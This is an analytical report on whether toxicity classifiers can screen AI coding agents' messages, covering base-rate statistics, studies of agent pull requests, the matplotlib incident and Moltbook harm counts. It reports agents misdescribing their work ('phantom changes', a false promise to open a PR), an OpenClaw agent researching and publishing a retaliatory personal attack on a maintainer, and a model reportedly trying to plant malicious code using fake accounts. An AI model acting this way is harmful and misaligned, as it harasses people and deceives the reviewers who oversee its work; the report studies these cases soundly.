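More training on a dataset enriched with toxic comments will not help here, because it teaches the classifier the wrong base rate again. A better repair is to adjust the scores. If a classifier's scores are accurate probabilities at a base rate of π, and the new base rate is π′, then

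new odds = old odds × [π′ / (1 − π′)] / [π / (1 − π)]

where the odds are the probability of toxicity divided by the probability of no toxicity. Going from 19% to 1% multiplies the odds by about 0.043. A comment that scored 0.90 now has a probability of only 0.28, and a threshold of 0.5 on the new scale corresponds to 0.96 on the old one. The adjustment requires a decent estimate of the new base rate, which nobody has for agents' messages. It also makes the classifier miss more toxic comments, since it only raises the bar and does not help to tell the two classes apart.

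In the third kind, concept shift, P(y|x) changes, so the same words get a different label. ToxiCR's rules count friendly swearing as toxic, while the Perspective team's guidelines do not. Even among software researchers, some label harsh remarks about oneself as toxic, while others do so only if the remarks contain profanity. Sarker and colleagues note that many gaming projects do not consider profanity offensive, but ToxiCR still flags it there.

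Retraining can correct for concept shift only if the new labels follow the new standard. More examples labelled under the old rules would just make the classifier apply those rules more consistently. A project might also tolerate swearing from its human contributors but not from an AI agent. The same sentence would then need a different label depending on its author, and a classifier that receives only the text could not follow both rules.

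These three shifts often happen together. Between the online comments and the code review comments in the 2020 benchmark, the vocabulary changed, the share of toxic comments fell from 33% to 20%, and different people applied different labelling rules. Retraining addressed all three shifts at once, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the jump from 41% to 88%. The Gitter test is more informative because it kept the labelling rules fixed, and there the transferred classifier came within a point of the retrained one.

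### How rarity affects precision

Suppose a classifier detects 90% of toxic comments and wrongly flags 3% of clean ones. These inputs are illustrative and do not come from any particular tool. With recall r, false positive rate f and base rate π,

precision = rπ / [rπ + f(1 − π)]

The table applies this to 10,000 comments at three base rates. The first is the share of toxic comments in ToxiCR's dataset.

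| Base rate | Toxic comments | Correct flags | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19% | 1,900 | 1,710 | 243 | 0.88 |
| 1% | 100 | 90 | 297 | 0.23 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 9 | 300 | 0.03 |

The classifier is equally good in all three rows. It raises about the same number of false alarms in the last two, but there are far fewer toxic comments to find. The middle row is close to real conditions on GitHub. In *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation*, 946 of 124,757 conversations (0.76%) were toxic, and Zhuo and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of 6 in 1,000 issues.

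A hand check of ToxiCR's flags on GitHub found a precision of 89%, much higher than its cross-validation results would suggest. In cross-validation, it wrongly flagged 373 of 15,819 clean comments, or 2.4%. At a base rate of 0.76%, that rate and a recall of 87% would give a precision of about 22%. Given its precision on GitHub and the number of comments it flagged there, ToxiCR must have wrongly flagged only about 0.085% of clean comments, or one in 1,200.

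The false positive rate was about 28 times lower on GitHub than in the test data, probably because ordinary clean comments are easy to classify. ToxiCR's dataset contains many clean comments that Perspective rated as suspicious, while most comments on a typical pull request are ones no detector would flag. The formula is correct, but its forecast is reliable only if the false positive rate stays the same outside the test data.

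The false positive rate could be higher on agents' messages. On the polite rewrites in the ToxiShield study, ToxiCR's rate was roughly 3%, about 35 times its rate on GitHub, though 3% may be an overestimate for agents' ordinary messages. Two people could measure precision by reading a few hundred flagged messages, as two people did for ToxiCR on GitHub. Recall would again be much harder to measure.

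## What coding agents write in public repositories

A toxicity classifier's performance on agents' messages depends partly on what those messages look like. In 2026 several research groups described them at scale, mostly using AIDev, a public collection of pull requests by OpenAI Codex, GitHub Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code. The most-studied part of AIDev is a set of 33,596 pull requests, which Duma and colleagues also examined. The data date from 2025, so they describe older agents than those in use today. Studies may also agree partly because they analysed the same pull requests.

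### Descriptions

*How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) measured 11 features of the 33,596 pull requests. Six of them concern the description: its length, and the number of headings, list items, code blocks, emojis and polite phrases per 1,000 characters.

The five agents wrote quite differently. Claude Code and Copilot both wrote long descriptions, but Claude Code used more emojis and Copilot used more code blocks. Cursor wrote mostly plain text with many polite phrases. Only Codex used headings and lists often.

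These results compare each agent with the average for the whole collection, so they don't give a typical length in characters. A long description with five headings can have a lower heading density than a short one with three, so Claude Code's descriptions may look less structured by this measure than they do on the page.

A description with headings, a list and sample code is very different from the short remarks used to train ToxiCR and ToxiShield. ToxiCR deletes symbols before it scores a message, so heading marks and bullets should mostly disappear. But it keeps the words inside code blocks, and fragments of code have already caused false alarms on machine-written text.

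### Review comments

*Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) collected 54,791 review comments by five agents from 342 Python repositories. It analysed the 54,713 comments from Copilot, Cursor and Codex, and Copilot wrote 83% of those.

The reported average length of the agents' comments is 790 characters, compared with 190 in an earlier dataset of human comments. Other results from the same study imply an average nearer 670, but either figure is far above the human one. A minority of very long comments raises the average substantially. The median was 356 characters for comments that developers acted on and 405 for the rest, still four or five times the median of 80 in ToxiShield's training data.

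At about six characters per word, the median comment has about 60 words and would usually fit within the 128-token limit that Anindya and colleagues used in their experiments. That limit would cut off the end of a 790-character comment. Comments about functional defects tend to be the longest, and the ones developers did not act on averaged 1,240 characters, more than the longest comment in ToxiShield's training data.

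*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) compares human and AI reviewers using 278,790 conversations about specific lines of code from 300 GitHub projects. The researchers used a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, to label the purpose of the comments. The last two rows of the table cover only reviews of human-written code.

| | Human reviewers | AI reviewers |
|---|---|---|
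| Reading ease (0 to 100, higher is easier) | 67–73 | 43–44 |
| Conversations with a code suggestion | 21% | 57% |
| Comments that ask a question | 43% | 4% |
| Comments that name a weakness and propose a fix, without a question | 31% | 88% |

AI reviewers mostly state what is wrong and how to fix it, whereas human reviewers often want to know why the author did something. AI reviewers also use longer words and sentences. These differences are a clear case of covariate shift for a classifier trained on people's comments.

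It is hard to predict whether the classifiers would flag too many agent messages or too few. Agents rarely swear, as far as anyone has reported, and the classifiers detect profanity best, so profanity should cause few false alarms. However, a blunt list of faults resembles harsh but acceptable criticism, which is probably scarce in ToxiShield's training data, so ToxiShield may flag it wrongly.

### Agents reviewing agents

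Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, searched a much larger collection of GitHub events for pull requests that AI both wrote and reviewed. They found 2.83 million pull requests by agents, of which 248,641 (8.8%) had at least one AI review. In 45,269 of these, the reviewer was a different product from the author. The number of agent pull requests with an AI review rose from fewer than 100 in the first quarter of 2025 to about 80,000 in the third.

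These are minimum counts. Many agents post through a person's account, so the researchers looked for traces such as a standard line at the end of the message. They set aside 38% of their candidate pull requests, nearly all because the only evidence was the name of the branch. Some messages in public data that look human therefore come from agents, which matters to anyone who wants to train a classifier only on human comments.

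Much of what one agent writes to another follows a template. CodeRabbit, an AI reviewer, puts a heading such as "Potential issue", "Refactor suggestion" or "Nitpick" above its substantive comments. It also posts standard notices, such as when it reaches a usage limit. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb had to remove repeated text before they could sort the comments reliably.

If a classifier wrongly flags a phrase in a template, it could raise the same false alarm on thousands of pull requests, rather than the single one caused by a phrase that a person writes once. Such errors are easy to find and fix, because a project can test each template once or delete the standard text before scoring.

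Agents also seldom get into long exchanges. Zhong and colleagues found that about 85% of the conversations an AI reviewer started ended with its first comment. In 94% of the 928 conversations where an agent reviewed an agent's code, the same agent was both author and reviewer. If hostility tends to build up over several replies, it has little chance to develop in these conversations.

### What people say to agents

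Two studies scored the tone of discussions around agents' pull requests. Both removed comments from bot accounts before scoring, so they measured how people respond to agents rather than the tone of the agents' own messages.

Watanabe and colleagues started with 94,865 comments and reviews. After they removed bots' messages and empty entries, 28,961 remained. Of these, 24,813 were in English, and they used a sentiment model trained on software engineering text to label each one positive, neutral or negative.

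Claude Code received the largest share of positive comments and Cursor the largest share of negative ones, while responses to Copilot were mostly neutral. The association between agent and sentiment was weak (Cramér's V of 0.13, on a scale from 0 to 1). Despite the negative comments, people merged 65% of Cursor's pull requests, the second-highest rate among the five agents. The researchers note that negative comments often concerned presentation.

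*More Code, Less Reuse* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared people's comments on agents' and humans' pull requests, using a sample of 3,858 pull requests from popular Python repositories. A model scored the comments for six emotions plus neutral, and neutral was the most common result for both groups. Comments on agents' pull requests scored higher for joy and sadness but lower for anger, disgust, fear and surprise.

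Reviewers were, if anything, slightly gentler with agents than with people. However, the model was trained on general English, and Huang and colleagues warn that it may be inaccurate on technical discussion. In the one repository where they checked for duplicated logic, the agents' code had nearly twice the redundancy score of people's code, so pleasant comments are poor evidence that the work was good.

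The filter for human comments is imperfect because some automated accounts are registered as ordinary users. Duma and colleagues found such accounts and removed 588 comments on agents' pull requests that the data had wrongly labelled as human.

### What agents say

A search of arXiv in early December 2026 found no study that runs ToxiCR or ToxiShield on coding agents' messages. Some researchers have proposed monitoring such discussions. Kamalı and colleagues, for example, outline a design for a "Toxicity Measurement Agent" that would watch review comments and prompt a repair when one is aggressive, but they report no test on agents' text.

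The closest thing to a direct test is *On the Footprints of Reviewer Bots' Feedback on Agentic Pull Requests* (Fatima, Nawaz and colleagues, 2026), which studied 7,416 comments by 29 reviewer bots on 4,532 pull requests from coding agents. GPT-5.1 labelled each comment as civil or uncivil, using the relevant code change as context, and rated 99.8% of them civil.

The remaining 0.2%, between 12 and 18 comments, used the word "useless" about redundant code, according to the researchers, which is mild by the standards of this field. ToxiShield's annotators might have counted such remarks as toxic, because its categories include abuse directed at code. It is less clear whether they would count under ToxiCR's rule about insults to "another person or entity".

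The 99.8% figure is less informative than it looks because more than half of the comments were status notices or other functional output, which is very unlikely to be rude.

The check on GPT-5.1's labels also provides almost no evidence about how much hostility the model misses. Researchers labelled 200 random comments by hand, and GPT-5.1 agreed with them perfectly on civility. But if only 0.2% of comments are uncivil, a random sample of 200 will contain none about two times out of three. The check is still good evidence that GPT-5.1 rarely calls a civil comment uncivil.

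Two other studies include measures of the agents' tone. Zhong and colleagues asked GPT-4.1-mini whether each comment was written in a kind way. It labeled about 99% or more of both human and agent comments as kind, so the label can't distinguish warm reviewers from cold ones. Watanabe and colleagues measured politeness by counting 15 phrases, such as "please", "sorry" and "happy to". The invented reply that falsely claims a full test run counts as polite by that measure because it includes the word "thanks".

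These findings suggest that open hostility is rare in agents' routine messages, and perhaps rarer than in people's, though the comparison with people is rough. *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* found that the share of toxic issues ranged from 0.58% in TypeScript projects to 1.06% in Python projects. But an issue is a discussion with several comments, and the study defined toxicity differently, so the figures of 0.2% and 1% do not establish a fivefold difference.

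Running ToxiCR on the 7,416 bot comments and reading whatever it flagged would be an easy and direct, if rough, test of false alarms. ToxiCR would raise about 6 false alarms at the rate seen on people's GitHub comments, and over 200 at the rate seen on ToxiShield's polite rewrites. Either result would be useful to a project considering screening agents' messages. The test could not measure recall, because a dozen or so mild remarks are too few and too similar to represent hostile messages in general.

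### Descriptions that do not match the code

The main evidence on accuracy comes from Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*. They took 23,247 closed pull requests from AIDev and gave each a score between 0 and 1 for how well its title and description fit its code changes. The score combines three simpler ones:

- Scope adequacy (s₁) is whether the length of the description suits the amount of code changed.
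- File-type consistency (s₂) is whether the kinds of file it mentions, such as tests or documentation, are among those changed.
- Task-type alignment (s₃) is whether its wording suits the type of task, such as a bug fix.

The formula is

s = 0.3 s₁ + 0.4 s₂ + 0.3 s₃

and a pull request with a score below 0.61 counts as highly inconsistent. File types get the most weight because they are the easiest to verify. If a description mentions new tests and no test file has changed, something is probably wrong.

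The threshold makes the measure fairly conservative. A description with perfect marks for scope and task type scores 0.6 + 0.4 s₂, which is below 0.61 only if s₂, its file-type consistency, is almost zero. A description that is perfect except for scope scores at least 0.7 and always passes. A pull request usually has to score poorly on two of the three components to be flagged.

To choose the threshold and check the score, two of the researchers labelled 600 pull requests as aligned, partially aligned or misaligned, with close agreement (kappa 0.89). When only the clearly misaligned ones counted as positive, the score had a precision of 0.742, a recall of 0.548 and an F1 of 0.63. These figures are consistent with the score correctly flagging 23 of 42 misaligned descriptions and wrongly flagging 8 others.

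The researchers also tried an embedding model, which turns the description and the code into lists of numbers and measures how similar they are. It did much worse, flagging 60% of all the pull requests, and only 8% of its flags in the labelled sample were correct.

By the main score, 406 of the 23,247 pull requests (1.7%) were highly inconsistent. The published confidence interval, 1.6% to 1.9%, accounts for chance variation but not for errors in the score. If the score's precision and recall were the same in the whole collection as in the labelled sample, the true number would be about 550, or 2.4%. It could well be higher, because about 5% of the labelled sample fell below the threshold, three times the share in the full collection, and oversampling low scores tends to inflate the recall estimate.

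The rate varied a lot between agents:

| Agent | Highly inconsistent | Accepted, if highly inconsistent | Accepted, otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 8.7% | 3.4% | 59.4% |
| Cursor | 4.5% | 67.7% | 73.3% |
| Claude Code | 0.9% | 50.0% | 69.3% |
| OpenAI Codex | 0.8% | 62.5% | 87.2% |
| Devin | 0.4% | 45.5% | 58.3% |

The acceptance rates for Claude Code and Devin rest on only 2 and 11 inconsistent pull requests.

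Gong and colleagues then sorted the mismatches into eight types, using 432 pull requests they had labelled partially aligned or misaligned, a broader group than the 406. The most common type, at 45.4%, was "phantom changes", where the description claims changes the agent never made. Another 22.0% left out significant changes, and 18.8% had placeholder or generic text. Because the 45.4% comes from the broader group, multiplying it by 1.7% does not give the share of all pull requests with phantom changes.

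### Did inconsistency cost acceptance?

People accepted 28.3% of the highly inconsistent pull requests and 80.0% of the others. Among those merged, the highly inconsistent ones took an average of 55.8 hours to merge, compared with 16.0 hours for the others. These differences may mean that reviewers notice when a description is wrong.

However, Copilot accounts for 234 of the 406 inconsistent pull requests, and people accepted only 8 of those. For the other agents, the figures in the table imply that people accepted about 62% of inconsistent pull requests and 82% of consistent ones. That gap is still considerable, and a regression that controlled for agent, task type and the size of the change also linked inconsistency to lower acceptance.

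The study cannot show why the others failed. A reviewer may have spotted the mismatch, or the code may have been bad or missing, in which case the description made no difference.

### Mismatch and motive

The score measures whether text and code match. It does not show why a mismatch occurred, and each of the common types has ordinary explanations.

Many phantom changes are probably unfinished work. An agent that opens a pull request with a plan, then stops before saving any code, leaves a description of changes that don't exist. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check that the code change isn't empty and to look for phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it". Phantom changes made up 74% of Copilot's mismatches, and unfinished work would also explain why people accepted so few of its inconsistent pull requests.

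Omissions can have a similarly ordinary cause. A description made by simply combining commit messages can miss an important change without any intent to hide it. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) recommends that agents' developers move beyond this method.

Gong and colleagues did not score human pull requests, so it is also unclear whether people do any better. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) offers a partial comparison between 24,014 pull requests by agents and 5,081 by people. On four measures of similarity between description and code, agents scored about the same as people or slightly higher. On one of them, the averages were 0.94 for agents and 0.93 for people.

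This is weak evidence that agents are as accurate as people. Two of the four measures count shared words, and the other two use embeddings, the general approach that worked badly for Gong and colleagues. A description of a time zone fix will resemble code about time zones whether or not the fix works. Ogenrwot and Businge also studied only merged pull requests, and most of the highly inconsistent pull requests in the other study were never merged.

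A language model that judges pull requests by reading both the description and the code may be swayed by presentation. In *VeeReview*, Dautovi and Wu (2026) used such a model to look for evidence that authors had checked their changes in 1,454 pairs of agent and human pull requests. They expected the agents' pull requests to lack this evidence more often, but the model marked it as missing more often in the human ones.

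Dautovi and Wu then adjusted for the size of the change, whether it included tests and whether it linked to an issue, which shrank the agents' advantage by 34% to 60%. For unit tests, which a fixed rule assessed without reading the description, the adjusted difference was no longer distinguishable from zero. They conclude that the model's judgements partly reflected how a pull request was presented. Their tool also agreed poorly with human labels, and the two human raters agreed poorly with each other, so the study is more useful as a warning about the method than as a comparison of agents and people.

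Developers say they are not easily persuaded by good prose. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, who wanted a limited scope, evidence of testing beyond the automatic checks, and a person who would answer for the change. They may act differently under time pressure, since most of the agents' pull requests in AIDev had no recorded review.

Review comments and replies also contain false statements. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 discussions in which developers had replied to an agent's comment without marking it as resolved. In 67, the developer rejected the agent's suggestion as incorrect. One agent warned that a change had removed the setup steps for Java, and the developer replied that those steps had never existed. The sample contains only disputed or unresolved comments, so 67 in 470 is not an error rate for agents in general.

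Repository data can show how often descriptions and code disagree, which agents and tasks have the most mismatches, and what reviewers did next, but not how many of the mismatches were deceptive.

Zhong and colleagues quote an exchange in which a reviewer on the Agoric project asked a coding agent to split off part of its work, and the agent promised to create a separate pull request. When the reviewer asked where it was, the agent replied that it could not create pull requests. Both of the agent's messages were civil and contained nothing that a toxicity classifier is meant to flag. The public thread does not include the agent's working notes, which might have shown whether it knew of this limit when it made the promise.

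## The matplotlib case: an agent's attack on a maintainer

Agents' routine messages on GitHub are nearly all civil, as far as anyone has measured, but in February 2026 an agent publicly attacked Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib. He described the attack in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), a series of four posts on The Shamblog. The agent's posts are also public, so we can compare its words with the rules that ToxiCR's raters used.

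### From pull request to public attack

The dispute began with a small task on matplotlib's public issue list, which was to make the library combine arrays faster. Shambaugh had found and measured the improvement himself. In the second part of *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, he says that writing up the task took him longer than making the change would have. He left it undone because the project reserves some easy tasks for new programmers to learn how to contribute.

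An AI agent named MJ Rathbun then opened a pull request with the change, using the GitHub account crabby-rathbun. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people run agents on their own computers with little supervision. By the agent's measurements, the new code cut the running time by 36%, from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds. Shambaugh closed the pull request, noting that the agent's website identified it as an AI and that the task was for human contributors.

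About half an hour later, according to DeepakNess's *OpenClaw bot shames a matplotlib maintainer*, the agent commented on the closed pull request with a link to a post on its own website. The post, about 1,100 words long and titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story", accused Shambaugh of prejudice and hypocrisy and blamed his decision on ego and fear of competition. To write it, the agent went through his past contributions to matplotlib and, Shambaugh says, searched the internet for personal information about him.

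The agent described its methods in a second post, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026). One section is headed "Counterattack", and the command that fetched Shambaugh's GitHub profile is labeled "Research the target". The agent listed "Research is weaponizable" among its lessons.

Shambaugh replied on the pull request that personal attacks like these would normally lead to an immediate ban, but that he would hold off. The agent also published an apology, preserved in Longterm Wiki's *Matplotlib Truce and Lessons Learned*, in which it admitted that its response was "personal and unfair", but it left the original attack online.

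### How far the agent acted alone

The agent's operator came forward anonymously six days after the attack. In a statement that Shambaugh published on The Shamblog, the operator called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent was to find bugs, fix them, open pull requests and blog often about its work. When it reported a comment on a pull request, the operator usually told it to respond without asking first.

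The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. After the agent reported the angry reaction on the pull request, the operator's only guidance was "you should act more professional".

The operator also released the file that defined the agent's personality. The file describes the agent as a "scientific programming God" and includes the instructions "Don't stand down" and "Swear when it lands". It also includes an instruction not to be an "asshole", and it does not mention retaliation. The agent could edit the file, and the operator did not know when some of the lines had appeared.

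Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person posing as an AI wrote it. One piece of evidence, which he reports in the third post on The Shamblog, is that the account was active on GitHub day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours into that period.

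This pattern is good evidence that software was running the account. It is weaker evidence that nobody ordered the attack, because the operator could have messaged the agent at any time, and outsiders have no record of any such messages. The operator is also anonymous, so the personality file could be made up. The AI Incident Database, which lists coverage such as The Register's *AI bot seemingly shames developer for rejected pull request* (2026), still describes the agent as having "allegedly" published the post.

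Shambaugh estimates a 95% chance that an AI agent wrote the post. A text classifier would give it the same score whoever wrote it, because the input would be the same words.

### Five phrases under ToxiCR's rules

The passages that Shambaugh quotes from the attack contain no profanity, but DeepakNess quotes a sentence from it that has a swear word. Under ToxiCR's rules, one swear word is enough to make a text toxic.

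The table shows how a rater applying the rules by hand might label five phrases from the post. The labels are not output from ToxiCR, which could score the phrases differently.

| Phrase | Rule that applies | Label |
|---|---|---|
| "so fucking absurd" | 1, profanity | Toxic |
| "his little fiefdom" | 3, insult | Toxic |
| "It's insecurity, plain and simple." | 3, insult | Probably toxic |
| "If an AI can do this, what's my value?" | None | Non-toxic |
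| "evaluate code on its merits" | None | Non-toxic |

Rule 1 covers the swear word even though it describes the situation rather than Shambaugh. "His little fiefdom" belittles him, so it counts as an insult. The remark about insecurity fits Rule 3 better than the catch-all for harmless comments because, in context, it is a contemptuous claim about a named person's character. This classification is less certain, since a rater could read the remark as a harsh opinion about his motives.

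The fourth phrase is a thought the agent made up and attributed to Shambaugh. A reader of the full post can see that it is meant to humiliate him, but the phrase itself contains no insult. The last phrase would be appropriate in any polite discussion of how to run a project.

Rule 4, on attacks against someone's identity, does not apply, because an accusation of prejudice does not target a trait such as religion.

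The post as a whole is therefore clearly toxic by these rules, even without the swear word. It is less certain that ToxiCR would detect the insults. Its random forest ignores any word that appears in fewer than 20 of the training comments, according to Sarker and colleagues, and "fiefdom" is unlikely to appear that often in code review. The classifier could miss "insecurity" for a different reason, since developers mostly use related words about software that attackers could break into. The BERT version can process rare words, but it also missed some insults that used them.

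Profanity can be a poor sign of hostility. The agent's personality file gives "that's fucking brilliant" as an example of swearing well, but Rule 1 counts that compliment as toxic. If an agent followed the file, the classifier could flag its praise and miss its accusation that a maintainer was insecure.

### The parts that were manipulative

Much of the post's force comes from passages that the rules would not flag. The agent presented its guesses about Shambaugh's motives as an explanation of what had "actually happened". He could not disprove a claim about his private thoughts, and a reader who accepted it had no reason to consider matplotlib's policy. Shambaugh says the post also used personal information to argue that he was "better than this", which combines flattery with pressure.

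The appeal to fairness is harder to judge. The agent pointed out that matplotlib had accepted a 25% speed improvement from Shambaugh but rejected its own 36% improvement. It also correctly said that he had closed the pull request because of who submitted it. Many people sincerely believe that a project should judge code and ignore its author, and arguing for that view is not manipulative.

But the agent did more than argue its case. In its first post, it dismisses the project's reason, that the task would help a human learn, as a cover for "control". It then asks readers whether they will let "gatekeepers like Scott Shambaugh" decide who may contribute. In the second post, it describes the attack as a "permanent public record", so punishing Shambaugh for his decision was part of the plan.

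The comparison of percentages was also a poor reason to merge the code. Shambaugh explains that the maintainers later decided the improvement was too fragile and too dependent on the machine to accept from anyone.

The post still persuaded people. Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side, generally where someone had linked directly to its post rather than to his account or the full discussion. This is the impression of one person, who was also the target, but it is consistent with how the post was written, since readers who saw only the agent's version would not know what it had left out.

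If a moderator deleted the swear word and every insult from the post, it would still contain the invented thoughts, the selective comparison and the call for readers to take sides, and it would still put pressure on Shambaugh to accept the code. A classifier that learned to flag appeals to fairness would also flag honest complaints from people whose work a project had rejected.

Shambaugh also says the post presented hallucinated details as fact. These would be deceptive only if the agent knew they were false. In its second post, which is the closest thing outsiders have to its working notes, the agent was open about wanting to retaliate but mentioned no plan to mislead anyone.

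### A filter on comments would have missed the post

The agent published its attack on its own website, so a toxicity filter on matplotlib's pull requests would have checked only the comment that linked to it. In that comment, the agent announced a "detailed response" to Shambaugh's "gatekeeping behavior" and ended with "Judge the code, not the coder. Your prejudice is hurting matplotlib."

Without the web address and Shambaugh's username, the comment has about 20 words, compared with 1,100 in the post. It contains no profanity or threats. A rater might call the remark about prejudice an insult under Rule 3 or treat it as blunt criticism of a decision. ToxiCR's cleaning step would have removed the web address, which was the only part of the comment that linked to the abuse in the post.

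A filter could instead follow links and score the linked pages, but most links in pull requests probably lead to documentation, test results and other issues, so the filter would process a lot of harmless text. Length would also be a problem, because a classifier with the 128-token limit from the ToxiShield experiments would process little beyond the opening of the agent's post, where the agent mostly complains that the pull request was closed.

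Following links would not help if an agent attacked someone without mentioning it on the pull request. Shambaugh learned of this post quickly because the agent tagged him and linked to it.

GitHub could have found the post more easily than matplotlib's maintainers, who had no reason to monitor a stranger's repository. The agent's website ran on GitHub Pages, GitHub's web hosting service, and the agent uploaded the post as a file in its own repository. A scan of the whole platform could have included that file, but it would also have had to cover a vast number of others.

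The operator could have used a filter to check everything the agent was about to publish, regardless of channel. But this depends on the operator wanting a filter, and this operator had told the agent to respond without asking and did not read the post before it went up.

### Other cases

There appears to be no second first-hand account of an agent publicly attacking a maintainer over a rejected contribution. Willison (2026) calls on people running similar agents not to let them do this, and compares the case with AI Village, whose agents had sent prominent open-source developers unsolicited "acts of kindness" in December. Those messages wasted people's time but did not attack them. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) reports a broader complaint about volume, with maintainers of smaller projects worried that they could not cope with a flood of submissions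 from agents.

In a more serious case of pressure and deception, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project during testing and used a fake account when challenged, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*, cites Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute for one of the model's messages to the maintainer, "I don't think your warning is fair," a sentence that breaks none of ToxiCR's rules.

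The matplotlib case shows that a coding agent outside a laboratory can produce a sustained personal attack on a reviewer, probably without being told to. If the personality file is genuine, the attack also didn't require an elaborate trick to get around the model's safety training.

The matplotlib case cannot show how often such attacks happen. An estimate would need a count of attacks and a count of comparable agents or messages, and nobody has either. The attack on Shambaugh became well known partly because he had the time and knowledge to investigate and write about it. Another maintainer might just block the account without writing about the attack.

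The low rates of incivility in public repositories do not settle the matter either. The comments found to be 99.8% civil came from reviewer bots, most of them presumably company products. MJ Rathbun was a home-made agent with a combative personality file, and its worst text appeared outside review comments. In November 2026, nine months after the attack, Matias (2026) was still asking on Mastodon whether anyone was collecting examples of harassment by AI agents.

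## Toxicity and manipulation measured in posts by AI agents

The agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh ran on OpenClaw. Many other OpenClaw agents post on a public forum called Moltbook, where researchers have counted hostile and manipulative posts. Those counts give a rough idea of how much harmful text from agents a toxicity detector could find.

### A forum for agents

Moltbook opened in January 2026 as a social network where AI agents post and people may only watch, although Huamani (2026), in *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world*, noted that some people appeared to be posing as agents. The site looks like Reddit, with comments, votes and thousands of discussion boards. According to *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026), an agent takes part after its owner installs Moltbook's instructions. The agent then regularly downloads a checklist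 from the site and follows it, reading the feed and sometimes commenting or writing a post.

These posts are useful evidence because language models wrote many of them for other agents to read, outside any experiment. Several research groups have also labelled the posts for toxicity and manipulation separately.

However, it is often unclear who is responsible for a post. Owners write the files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. In *When Agents Talk*, the AI security company 10a Labs (2026) says that people can also get past the site's verification test and post through an agent's account. It cites an estimate that most active accounts may involve human influence. A hostile post could therefore come from a person, from an agent whose owner told it to be hostile, or from an agent acting on its own.

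The setting also differs from code review. An agent on Moltbook has no pull request to defend and needs nobody's approval.

### The 10a Labs count

10a Labs collected 228,684 posts that about 39,500 accounts published between January 28 and February 13. A language model separated benign posts from harmful ones, then assigned the harmful ones to three classes.

| Class | What it covers | Posts | Share of all posts |
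|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | Harassment, insults, hate speech, demeaning language | 8,453 | 3.7% |
| Manipulative | Covert pressure, false authority, fear appeals, demands for obedience | 29,449 | 12.88% |
| Malicious | Scams, theft of credentials, harmful commands | 3,378 | 1.48% |
| Harmful, but not classified | | 513 | 0.22% |
| All harmful | | 41,793 | 18.28% |

Experts at the company checked about 400 of the model's labels by hand. They judged the model reliable on benign, toxic and malicious posts, and disagreed with it most often about manipulative ones. They gave no agreement rate, and they used the results to improve the model's instructions, so the check was not an independent test of the final version. A security specialist separately reviewed the posts the model had flagged as malicious.

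The manipulative class is the largest and the least certain. 10a Labs warns that it may be too broad. For example, the class definition covers "anti-human" rhetoric, but an agent can complain about humans without trying to manipulate anyone.

### What a perfect toxicity detector would find

A detector that flagged all 8,453 toxic posts and nothing else would have perfect precision and recall for toxicity, but it would find only about 20% of the 41,793 harmful posts. It would miss the rest because they belong to classes it is not built to detect.

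The true overlap could be larger because 10a Labs gave each post only one label, for the most severe class that applied. A post that insulted its readers and then demanded their obedience would count as manipulative, but a toxicity detector might still catch it because of the insult.

Let q be the share of manipulative and malicious posts that are also toxic. There are 32,827 posts in those two classes, so a perfect toxicity detector would find

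share found = (8,453 + 32,827q) / 41,793

This comes to 28% if q is 0.1, 40% if q is 0.25, and 60% if q is 0.5. 10a Labs did not report q. Someone could estimate it by reading a few hundred of the manipulative posts and counting how many also contain insults or threats.

The 20% figure would also be too low if the manipulative class were too broad. If half of the manipulative labels were wrong, only about 27,000 posts would be harmful, and toxic posts would make up 31% of them even with no overlap between the two classes.

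### One account's effect on the numbers

*Humans welcome to observe* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the first large study of toxicity on Moltbook, used GPT-5.2 to label 44,376 posts from before February 1. Its definitions were almost the same as those 10a Labs later used. It found that 10.44% of the posts were toxic, 6.71% manipulative and 1.43% malicious. Toxic posts therefore made up 56% of the harmful ones, compared with 20% in the 10a Labs study.

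Most of this difference comes from one hour, 16:00 to 17:00 UTC on January 31, when 3,987 of the 4,634 toxic posts appeared. Jiang and colleagues also found 4,535 nearly identical posts by one account, Hackerclaw, with slogans such as "AI Agents United" and "No more humans". 10a Labs dates the main burst, 4,999 posts, to a single minute of that hour.

Excluding that hour, Jiang and colleagues' data contain 647 toxic, 2,002 manipulative and 600 malicious posts. Toxic posts then make up about 20% of these harmful posts and 1.8% of all posts.

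The match with the 10a Labs figure is partly luck. The two datasets cover some of the same days, and the 10a Labs total still includes the flood. 10a Labs attributes 7,179 posts to two spam campaigns that one person probably ran, and 5,295 of these repeated the slogans. If we remove both campaigns, the toxic share of harmful posts could be anywhere from 9% to 24%, depending on whether the model had labelled the slogans toxic. (This assumes that it had labelled all 7,179 harmful in some way.)

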